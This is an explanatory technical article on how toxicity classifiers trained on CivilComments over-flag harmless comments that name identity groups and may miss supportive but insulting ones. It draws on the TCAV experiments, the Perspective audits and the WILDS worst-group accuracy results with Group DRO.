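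A classifier that uses only these two cues has to give all 314 comments the same score, about 0.09. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels them all non-toxic, so it is right about 286 and misses all 28 toxic comments.

By the same arithmetic, a bare mention of a group raises the score. In the whole archive, 8.0% of comments are toxic, or odds of 0.087. Among comments that mention homosexuality, the odds are 0.40, about 4.6 times as high.

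But a mention alone doesn't raise a comment's score above 0.5, so praise can change the decision only when something else has also raised the score. The table below adds a mild insult that is eight times as common in toxic comments as in others, which is also an invented figure.

| Cues in the comment | Odds | Score | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.08 | Pass |
| Mention of homosexuality | 0.40 | 0.28 | Pass |
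| Mention and support | 0.10 | 0.09 | Pass |
| Insult | 0.70 | 0.41 | Pass |
| Mention and insult | 3.2 | 0.76 | Flag |
| Mention, support and insult | 0.79 | 0.44 | Pass |

The classifier flags a comment containing the insult only if the comment also mentions homosexuality, and it passes the comment again when support is added. This same behavior leads it to wrongly flag the 24% of comments in the fifth row that are harmless and to miss the toxic comments in the last row.

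The table multiplies the cues as if they were independent, which is probably wrong for the last row. Raters who object to an insult are likely to object even if the comment also praises someone, so the true share of toxic comments in that row could be well above 44%. A classifier like BERT can learn this dependence from enough examples.

### Shortcuts that classifiers have learned

A "shortcut" is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Classifiers learn even rare shortcuts. In an experiment from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), certain actors' names appeared only in positive reviews and others only in negative ones. With such names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained a name linked to positive reviews. At 1%, it misclassified every review containing a name linked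 to the opposite label.

Raters marked about 0.6% of the comments in CivilComments as mentioning homosexuality, and the true share is probably higher because most of the archive has no identity labels. Such comments are therefore common enough for a classifier to learn from. Supportive wording is a much less reliable cue than the planted names, but in the experiment, names that sometimes appeared in the other class also affected the classifier.

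Some shortcuts that classifiers learn lead them to label a comment "non-toxic". *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024) describes a dataset in which 81% of the non-toxic responses contained "I'm sorry", and a classifier learned to associate the phrase with harmlessness. In an example closer to praise, *Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports that a hate-speech detector often missed hateful statements containing the word "love", including one whose writer loves it when brown people leave the office. That writer is hostile, so the example shows only that positive words can hide hostility.

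### An experiment on sentiment

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is). The classifier was built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and trained on about 1.8 million comments from CivilComments. Its makers also trained it to predict which groups a comment mentions, a technique that reduces wrongful flags on comments about those groups.

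The researchers chose 500 adjectives that can describe people and used published pleasantness ratings to sort them into five equal bands, from very negative to very positive. They then put each adjective into the sentence "They are ___."

The researchers used a method called TCAV (Testing Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how the classifier's score changes when a text becomes slightly more like the sentences in one band. Scoring these sentences directly would reveal little, because "They are terrible" might refer to computers. The classifier turns every text into an embedding before it computes a score. Averaging the embeddings of 50 sentences from one band gives a direction, v, that represents that level of sentiment. The researchers then took 1,000 random tweets and calculated whether moving each tweet's embedding a tiny step along v would raise its toxicity score. The step raises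 the score h(e) of an embedding e when the slope ∇h(e)·v is positive. The TCAV score is the share of tweets for which this happens, averaged over 100 random draws of sentences.

Very negative wording scored 0.87, so it raised the toxicity score of 87% of the tweets. Negative wording scored 0.47, and the other three bands scored 0, as did the random text the researchers used as a control. A TCAV score counts only increases, so a 0 doesn't show whether positive wording lowers toxicity scores, or by how much.

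They also added the sentences to the tweets and compared the toxicity scores before and after. Very negative sentences raised the average by 0.22 and negative ones by 0.12, while very positive ones lowered it by only 0.01. That small drop is weak evidence against the idea that praise lowers scores, because random tweets can score too low to fall much further. One of their examples, "I saw these people", scores 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raises it to 0.56, and adding "They are wonderful" leaves it at 0.01.

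### Adding the name of a group

Next, Nejadgholi and colleagues replaced "They" with the name of a group and kept the same adjectives. The TCAV scores for toxicity were as follows.

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
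| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even very positive sentences about gay people and Black people raised the toxicity score of more than nine in ten tweets. Naming these groups raised the score more than the praise lowered it, even though the classifier's makers had already tried to reduce the effect of naming a group. The problem was different for disabled people, since hostile descriptions of them barely changed the score.

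The rows also give some support to the idea that praise lowers scores. For every group where adding a neutral sentence raised the scores of some tweets, adding a very positive one raised the scores of fewer. The number fell to zero for trans people and immigrants, partway for Muslims, and slightly for gay people and Black people. The scores themselves could have changed more than the slight drops suggest, because a tweet counts the same whether its score rises a little or a lot.

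The pattern is clearer in the classifier's separate score for insults. Neutral sentences about Black people had a TCAV score of 0.95 for insult, and those about gay people had 0.91. Very positive sentences scored 0 for all seven groups. This result may be more relevant than the one for overall toxicity if the toxic comments that Yu and colleagues' classifier missed contain insults aimed at a group's opponents.

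### Support that uses negative words

People also support a group by condemning how others treat it, which usually takes negative words. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues tested three classifiers, one of them trained on CivilComments. They used 140 hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting," and 140 that object to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." All three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

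In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found something similar in real comments. They had one language model propose patterns in CivilComments text, kept the ten that best predicted a label, and had another model rewrite comments to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning. In a BERT classifier, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the estimated probability of toxicity by 49 percentage points on average, and removing words such as "racism" and "sexism" lowered it by 48. These figures probably overstate the effect of each pattern, because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once.

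All ten patterns raised the toxicity score, and none was a form of praise. The search could have selected patterns that predict "non-toxic", so this result is some evidence that praise is not a major shortcut. But the search covered only patterns that a short program can check, such as lists of words, and a positive attitude is hard to define that way.

These results do not fit well with the slice that Yu and colleagues found. ChatGPT described the comments in it as defending marginalised groups, and one of the ten published comments says that racism is rife. Words like "racism" should make a classifier more likely to flag a comment.

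### Tests on newer models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the sentiment test on a newer classifier trained on CivilComments. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reports a related test on a classifier built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. This newer model still used group names as a shortcut for judging toxicity. Replacing one identity with another changed the log-odds of toxicity by 0.45 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6. For the most affected tenth of comments, the factor was about three or more.

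Ranjbar and colleagues then added a correction that reduced the average factor to about 1.3. It also made toxic comments that mention a group slightly harder to tell from harmless comments that don't, probably because the mention had helped the classifier catch them.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), praise for a group did not make Llama-3, Meta's general-purpose language model, less likely to label short test sentences as hateful. The model wrongly labelled 14.7% of positive statements about groups as hateful, compared with 8.0% of neutral ones. It made the same mistake with 94% of statements that quoted hate speech to condemn it. None of these statements was hateful, so the test can't show whether praise would stop the model from detecting real abuse.

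*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests four current language models with 421 sentence templates, inserting each of seven groups into otherwise identical sentences. Like the ModernBERT test, it changes the group and keeps the attitude fixed. Testing the explanation for the slice requires changing the attitude while keeping the group fixed.

### How far this explains the slice

The 2022 experiment shows that a classifier trained on CivilComments reacts strongly to negative wording, and that positive wording can weaken the effect of naming a group. The researchers used random tweets and didn't measure whether praise lowered the scores of toxic ones, so the experiment doesn't show that positive wording makes a classifier miss toxic comments.

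Sentiment also differs from attitude. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the examples "Muslims are grieving", which is negative but not abusive, and "You are so smart for a woman", which uses a positive word to insult. The supportive comment about transgender people in the slice says that they "just want to exist and live", with no praising adjective in the printed part. The classifier may have learned to recognise this kind of support, but an experiment with sentences like "Muslims are wonderful" can't show whether it has.

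The two classifiers also differ. Yu and colleagues used a version of BERT without the extra training on group mentions, so naming a group may have raised its scores even more. If so, praise would have had to lower the score by more for the classifier to miss a toxic comment. Other explanations for the slice, such as length and formal tone, therefore have not been ruled out.

### The missing test

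A better experiment would change a toxic comment's attitude toward a group and leave its insult intact. Here is an invented set:

- "My Muslim neighbours are kind people, and you are a clown."
- "My Muslim neighbours are local people, and you are a clown."
- "My Muslim neighbours are rude people, and you are a clown."

The three sentences have the same length, group and insult. The comparison between "kind" and "local" matters most, because "rude" adds hostility. If praise offsets the insult, the first sentence should score lower than the second. If praise divided the odds by four, as in the invented odds example, a score of 0.76 would fall to 0.44, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the comment.

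Real comments would make a stronger test than invented sentences. Without looking at the classifier's scores, researchers could choose toxic comments that insult someone outside the group, then edit only the words about the group. Raters would need to confirm that each edited comment is still toxic. Repeating the test with "dentist" in place of "Muslim" would show whether praise for anyone has the same effect, and removing the insult would show whether the insult affects the score at all.

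Yue and Vance have already made edits of this kind to CivilComments on a large scale in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's language model, labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Its labels also showed toxicity rising with a reply's depth in a thread, a trend absent from the raters' labels. In a sample of about 60,000 comments, rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of that false trend.

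A clear result on other comments would show only that praise can make a classifier miss an insult. To test whether praise caused the misses in the slice, researchers could take the comments the classifier missed there, replace the praise with neutral wording of the same length, and count how many it then catches.

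## The 2019 audit of Perspective: harmless comments flagged for naming a group

The evidence for the opposite error, flagging harmless comments that name a group, is older and much stronger. In a 2017 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Engadget reported that Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" 87% toxic and "I am a man" among the least toxic phrases. Jigsaw replied that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives. The database's *Incident 13*, which covers Perspective's scores for women and minority groups, dates the problem to February 2017 and lists eight reports. In September 2017, Fortune reported that Jigsaw was changing its training data to address the problem.

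Jigsaw's slides for Data Council list typical scores from a classifier trained without precautions. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a one-line definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the festival announcement and narrowly pass the definition.

According to Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already checked the raters' labels for accuracy, and the classifier had done well on test data. Neither step was likely to reveal this error. If most comments containing "gay" in the training data are toxic, the same is probably true of test data from the same source, so a classifier that flags them all will usually be right.

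### Tracing the error to the training data

Jigsaw's researchers explained the cause in a paper on a similar classifier, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

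The researchers drew up a list of 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since 9.6% of their test sample was toxic, nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were probably toxic. The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black".

Google's teaching page says that most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. The Wikipedia counts support this for "gay" but not for "muslim" or "black". The page may describe a different training set, or it may overstate the imbalance.

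Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm from a high score depends on what a site does with it. If the site removes every comment above a threshold, its readers will find it harder to discuss topics that involve the word "gay". If moderators instead check all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Adding harmless examples

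To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the words that were overrepresented in toxic comments. Suppose 60 of 100 short comments containing a word are toxic, while the average for short comments is 10%. Adding 500 harmless short texts with that word lowers the toxic share to 60 in 600, or 10%. Dixon and colleagues did this separately for each range of lengths because toxic comments tended to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length.

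Harmless comments containing these words were scarce, so the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data and assumed that they were not toxic. Raters checked 1,000 of these passages and judged 99.5% of them non-toxic. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen additions. They trained each version ten times to average out chance differences.

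They then filled sentence templates with identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. One harmless template describes people of the named group as just like everyone else, and one toxic template is "I hate all" followed by the group's name.

Part of the evaluation used AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic comment outscores every non-toxic one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

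| | Original data | Random additions | Harmless mentions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences between terms in wrongful flags | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Differences between terms in misses | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

For the last two rows, the researchers compared the error rate for each term with the rate for all the template sentences and added up the gaps. The total for wrongful flags fell by 29%, and the random additions produced no similar drop. These totals are too large for one run over about 50 terms, so they probably cover all ten runs. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11.

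The total for misses also fell, by 16%. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the repair caused more under-flagging. The total measures how unequal the miss rates are across terms, so it wouldn't rise if the classifier started missing more toxic sentences for every term equally.

### From one measure to three

A classifier can have a high AUC within every group and still be biased against one of them. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with simulated comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short". The AUC was 0.93 for each word separately, but only 0.79 when they combined the comments. All the comments containing "short" scored too high, so the harmless ones outscored many toxic comments containing the other words.

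Their first solution was "pinned AUC", which mixes comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole set and calculates the AUC for the mixture. The same team soon found a flaw in this metric. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) removed half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay" and scored the rest with the same version of Perspective. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 because the test now contained fewer of the sentences it got wrong. In real data the share of toxic comments differs between groups, so pinned AUC can make a classifier look better for one group than for another even when it is equally biased against both.

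For the main audit, Borkan and colleagues therefore used three AUCs, each comparing a set of toxic comments with a set of non-toxic comments. In the AUCs' names, "positive" means toxic, "subgroup" means comments that mention the group, and "background" means the other comments.

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the group. A low value means the classifier has trouble telling them apart.
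- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with non-toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to over-flagging of the group's harmless comments.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments from the background with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to under-flagging.

### Eight scores by hand

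The comments and scores below are invented.

| Comment | Mentions gay people | Raters' label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opens at nine." | No | Non-toxic | 0.05 |
| "The mayor's budget makes no sense." | No | Non-toxic | 0.20 |
| "What a silly man you are." | No | Toxic | 0.60 |
| "Shut up, you disgusting idiot." | No | Toxic | 0.90 |
| "The vote on gay marriage is on Tuesday." | Yes | Non-toxic | 0.35 |
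| "My brother is gay." | Yes | Non-toxic | 0.70 |
| "Gay couples make fine parents, you buffoon." | Yes | Toxic | 0.40 |
| "Gay people are disgusting." | Yes | Toxic | 0.80 |

Each AUC compares two toxic comments with two non-toxic ones, which makes four pairs. A pair is in the right order if the toxic comment has the higher score.

| Measure | Toxic scores | Non-toxic scores | Pairs in the right order | Value |
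|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.35, 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier both over-flags and under-flags comments about gay people. It flags "My brother is gay" but doesn't flag the supportive comment that calls the reader a buffoon. Someone reading the AUCs would conclude that it only over-flags such comments, because BPSN AUC is low and BNSP AUC is perfect. BPSN AUC is low because "My brother is gay" scores higher than a real insult.

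### Results on template sentences

The audit compared Perspective's first toxicity classifier with its sixth version, which Jigsaw built using the repair. The first test used the same 77,000 template sentences. These are the results for six of the terms, with the first version's value listed first.

| Term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98, 1.0 | 0.43, 0.91 | 1.0, 1.0 |
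| gay | 0.98, 1.0 | 0.57, 0.84 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| lesbian | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.67, 0.98 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| transgender | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.93, 0.99 | 0.98, 1.0 |
| straight | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.94, 0.98 |
| lgbtq | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.95, 0.99 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without that word 57% of the time, which is worse than chance. The rate fell to 9% in the sixth version. For "gay", it fell from 43% to 16%.

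The repair reduced the error but did not remove it. Borkan and colleagues also calculated an "average equality gap", which compares the scores of harmless comments about a group with those of other harmless comments, and does the same for toxic comments. A harmless sentence containing "gay" scored higher than one without it about 98% of the time in the first version and about 97% in the sixth. By the sixth version, harmless sentences containing "gay" scored below most toxic sentences, but their scores were still unusually high for harmless ones.

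Under-flagging was rare in this test. BNSP AUC was lowest for "straight" and "lgbtq", and it rose for both in the sixth version. But the test could hardly have detected missed toxic comments that support a group, because none of the toxic templates that Dixon and colleagues print praises a group and insults someone else. In those templates, the speaker either attacks the named group or claims to belong to it and then insults the reader.

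### Results on real comments

The second test used comments from the CivilComments data, in which raters had marked the groups mentioned. Both versions of Perspective did worse on these comments than on the templates, and their results varied more between groups. This is unsurprising, since real comments are less clear-cut and raters' labels are less reliable.

The main finding still held. Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC tended to be low and BNSP AUC higher, so the classifiers mostly erred by scoring harmless comments about groups too high. The problem was worst for groups that people often attack online, such as Black people, gay people and Jews, and mildest for men, Christians and Asian people.

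Comment length made a large difference. Among comments of under 100 characters that mention gay or lesbian people, the first version gave harmless and toxic comments almost the same range of scores. The sixth version gave the harmless ones lower scores. It also did better on short comments about most other groups, but not on those about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless training examples. This is fairly good evidence that the added examples caused the improvement, since other changes between the versions would probably have helped with those two groups too.

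When the researchers included longer comments, the two versions differed much less. Jigsaw had added most of its examples to short texts, where the imbalance was greatest. The original version had also done worse on short comments, so the added examples mainly raised its performance on them to the level of the rest. The improvement may not extend to long comments, which matters here because the supportive comments in Yu and colleagues' slice seem to be long.

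### Later tests of Perspective

Other researchers also found this error. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) collected 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, and assumed that none was toxic. Perspective flagged 10.3% of them, including "When bias drives discipline, black girls miss out on the chance to learn". The paper does not report how many of the politicians' other tweets Perspective flagged, so it is unclear how much of the 10.3% was due to naming a group.

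*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is separate from its toxicity score, on short sentences with clear labels. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective wrongly flagged 16% of neutral statements, such as "I live with two [group members]", and 46% of positive ones, such as "I love [group]".

That result is evidence against the idea that praise lowers a classifier's scores, but it isn't decisive, because the two sets of sentences differ in more than attitude. "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by only one word, whereas the neutral sentences don't look much like attacks. Perspective also flagged more than 80% of sentences that quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it. Its accuracy was about 80% for each of the seven groups tested, so the group a sentence named seemed to matter less by then.

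In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services on sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates, swapping minority terms for majority ones (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). In all five, terms for LGBTQIA+ people still raised the scores on average. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of the wrongful flags they examined for Perspective, compared with between 15% and 27% for the other four services. Jigsaw is closing Perspective, according to a notice that Yue cites.

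Four current language models seem to mostly avoid this problem, at least in short test sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that apparent differences in how often the models over-flagged sentences about each group largely disappeared when it compared identical sentences about different groups. The differences had come from slurs that group members use about themselves, which the test set includes for only some groups.

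### How one classifier can make both errors

A classifier can score comments that mention a group too high on average and still score some of the toxic ones too low. In the eight invented comments, those that mention gay people average 0.56 and the others 0.44, but the toxic comment that speaks well of gay people scores only 0.40.

BNSP AUC doesn't reflect that miss because the comment still scores higher than the harmless remarks about libraries and budgets it is compared with. Most harmless comments on other subjects score very low, so a toxic comment can outscore nearly all of them and still fall below the threshold.

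Subgroup AUC does register a problem, since "My brother is gay" outscores the supportive toxic comment. But it can't show whether the harmless comment scored too high or the toxic one too low. If the toxic comment had scored 0.65 instead of 0.40, the classifier would have caught it at a threshold of 0.5, but all three AUCs would have been the same.

In real data, a small set of missed comments would also be hard to notice, because it would barely change the averages. Suppose that 5% of a group's toxic comments are supportive, and that each of these outscores only half of the group's harmless comments, while each of the other toxic comments outscores 90% of them. Subgroup AUC would then be 0.88 instead of 0.90. If the supportive ones outscore 90% of harmless background comments and the rest outscore 97%, BNSP AUC would drop only from 0.970 to 0.967.

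The average equality gap is more informative here, and the audit's results for real comments weakly suggest under-flagging. For toxic comments, the gap is 0.5 minus the chance that a toxic comment from the background scores higher than a toxic comment that mentions the group, so a value of −0.1 would mean that the background comment scores higher 60% of the time. Borkan and colleagues report that the values tended to be negative for toxic comments and positive for harmless ones. They take the whole set of results as a sign that harmless comments scored too high, but the negative values also mean that toxic comments mentioning a group tended to score lower than other toxic comments.

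This shows that Perspective's errors on real comments went in both directions. It doesn't show that the comments with low scores were supportive, or that they fell below any particular threshold. They might have been milder or longer. In the templates, by contrast, toxic sentences containing "gay" or "homosexual" scored higher than other toxic sentences, perhaps because so many of them were plain attacks on the group.

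Reichert and colleagues report that the classifiers they trained on CivilComments also wrongly flagged harmless comments and missed toxic ones two to three times as often when the comments mentioned an identity. One of their best classifiers had a wrongful-flag rate of 3% on comments that mentioned an identity and 1% on other comments, and its miss rates were 8% and 3%.

The gap in misses is probably much smaller than that. A classifier that missed only 8% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones would have an AUC well above the reported 0.76, so the percentages appear to be shares of all comments. About 15% of the comments that mention an identity were toxic, compared with 7% of the others. If so, the classifier missed roughly 54% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and 44% of the rest, though rounding in the published figures could make the true gap much narrower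 or wider. The gap in wrongful flags stays at about three to one, because most comments in both sets are harmless.

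## Accuracy by identity group and by other slices

The AUCs in the 2019 audit compare scores without setting a threshold, so they don't show how many comments about each group a site would wrongly flag or miss. The WILDS benchmark, released in 2020, counts those errors. Its version of CivilComments has become a standard test, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still used it unchanged.

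### Eight identities, sixteen groups

The WILDS version contains about 450,000 comments and tracks eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. It merges some of the original labels to get groups large enough to measure. "LGBTQ" covers gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people, and "other religions" covers Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists, among others. The dataset leaves out mental illness as an identity because too few comments mention it.

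They then split the comments for each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. Accuracy is the share of comments the classifier labels toxic in a toxic group, or non-toxic in a non-toxic group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the 16 accuracies.

Without the split by label, two identities could have the same accuracy even if a classifier flagged many harmless comments about one and missed many toxic comments about the other. The groups overlap, since a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to a group for each. Comments that mention none of the eight identities count only towards average accuracy.

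### Training on the worst group's loss

Standard training makes the average loss over all comments as small as possible. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) works on the highest group average instead. It looks for the classifier f that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss of f on group g)

Suppose one group has 900 comments and another has 100. Classifier A has an average loss of 0.2 on the large group and 1.0 on the small one, while classifier B has 0.35 and 0.6. Over all 1,000 comments, A averages 0.28 and B about 0.38, so A is better by the standard training objective. B is better by the group DRO objective, which compares the classifiers on their worst groups, because its highest group loss is 0.6 and A's is 1.0. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of the groups with high losses.

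The benchmark's makers tried several methods on DistilBERT, with five runs of each. These are the average results on the test data.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments sampled equally often | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO with two groups (toxic, non-toxic) | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO with four groups (toxic or not, mentions Black people or not) | 89.9% | 70.0% |

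Sampling toxic comments more often produces nearly all of the rise from 56.0% to 70.0% that people often credit to Group DRO. The remaining 0.8-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

The standard classifier's main weakness was under-flagging. It caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions, for example.

Splitting the training data into finer groups didn't help much. Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of the eight identities and the toxic label, did about as well as the simpler versions. Training with separate groups for comments that mention Black people slightly improved accuracy on those comments but lowered it on some others, including harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

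### Errors for each identity

The benchmark paper also reports accuracy for all 16 groups, using the two-group version of Group DRO. The table shows these figures as error rates, along with the share of each identity's test comments that are toxic.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
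| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

Over-flagging is worst for comments that mention Black people, white people or LGBTQ people. A harmless comment that mentions Black people is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one that mentions Christians. The rate for comments that mention white people is probably high because many of them are about race relations and mention Black people too.

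The groups rank in almost the same order by rate of wrongful flags as by base rate of toxicity, with only men and other religions out of order. A classifier that treats the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity would produce this pattern.

Under-flagging is worst for comments that mention Christians and mildest for those that mention Black or white people, roughly the reverse of over-flagging. The differences between groups are much smaller than for over-flagging, though, and several are within the variation between runs. The classifier does fairly badly on both measures for comments that mention LGBTQ people or Muslims. It wrongly flagged about 770 harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people and missed about 320 toxic ones.

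Some of these errors may come from the labels. Raters may disagree more about comments on race than about comments on Christianity, and even a very good classifier would then score lower on the comments about race.

### What a higher worst-group score costs

*Change is Hard* compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including CivilComments, and reports precision as well as accuracy. Precision is the share of a classifier's predictions of one class that are correct, and "worst-case precision" is the precision for the class where it is lowest. On CivilComments that class is "toxic", so worst-case precision is the share of toxic flags that are correct.

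| Use of identity labels | Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To choose the final version only | Standard | 85.4% | 63.2% | 57.6% |
| To choose the final version only | Group DRO | 83.1% | 69.5% | 52.0% |
| To train and to choose | Standard | 85.4% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| To train and to choose | Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 49.6% |

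Average accuracy is lower than in WILDS mainly because this version of the data, which Yu and colleagues also used, has a larger share of toxic comments.

The models in the first two rows were trained without identity labels, so Group DRO could only balance toxic comments against non-toxic ones. The researchers used identity labels afterwards to choose among the trained versions. The 6.3-point gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore not evidence that training on identity groups works.

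The published averages imply roughly the following errors for the first two rows, per 1,000 test entries, of which 179 are toxic:

| | Toxic entries caught | Toxic entries missed | Non-toxic entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 125 | 54 | 92 |
| Group DRO | 139 | 40 | 129 |

Group DRO catches about 13 or 14 more toxic comments and wrongly flags about 36 more harmless ones, which is between two and three extra wrongful flags for each extra toxic comment caught. Average accuracy and precision both fall because most of the extra flags are wrong.

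Group DRO barely changed the overall AUC, from 0.898 to 0.899, so it was no better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. It mostly made the classifier more likely to flag comments, and lowering the standard classifier's threshold might have had much the same effect.

This is a general problem with worst-group accuracy, which measures the share of each group that the classifier labels correctly but not how many of its flags are wrong. When the group with the lowest accuracy consists of toxic comments, flagging more comments raises the score until a non-toxic group has the lowest accuracy. Across the models in *Change is Hard*, higher worst-group accuracy was associated with lower worst-case precision on several datasets.

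Group DRO reached 70.6% when identity labels were available in training, only about a point higher than without them. That score is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the final versions by their scores on the test data. Simply sampling every group equally often did better in the same setting, at 73.3%.

When the researchers had no identity labels, even for choosing the final version, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 61.5%, slightly below the 63.2% for standard training. The run that scored 69.5% used the same training method, so the labels seem to have been most useful for picking a version that did reasonably well on every identity.

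### Newer results on the same groups

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of the classifier, without using identity labels. For each text pattern that their search had found, such as terms for sexual orientation, they made four groups: toxic and non-toxic comments with and without the pattern. They then trained on equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on the 16 WILDS groups matched the 70.1% that earlier work had reached by retraining the last layer with hand-labelled identity groups.

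That is useful for sites whose data has no identity labels. But none of the patterns was a form of praise, so there is no particular reason to expect the method to improve how the classifier handles supportive comments.

Over-flagging can still be severe. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the classifier's accuracy was lowest, at 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, more than half of which it wrongly flagged. The model was light, taking about a minute to fit on a desktop computer, and larger models may do much better.

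Group DRO can also lower accuracy on some groups while raising it on others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested it on a dataset called Squares, where the original classifier got nearly every example in the minority groups wrong. Group DRO got about half of them right, but accuracy on the majority groups fell. On another version of Squares, accuracy rose a lot on the minority groups and fell only a little on the majority groups, so the size of the loss depends on the data.

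*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest published score, with 94.2% average accuracy and 82.6% worst-group accuracy for a newer Jigsaw model. It compares these with the 56.0% and 70.0% from WILDS, but the figures may not be comparable because the paper describes its worst-group accuracy as the lowest among eight identity groups, apparently without splitting each group into toxic and non-toxic comments.

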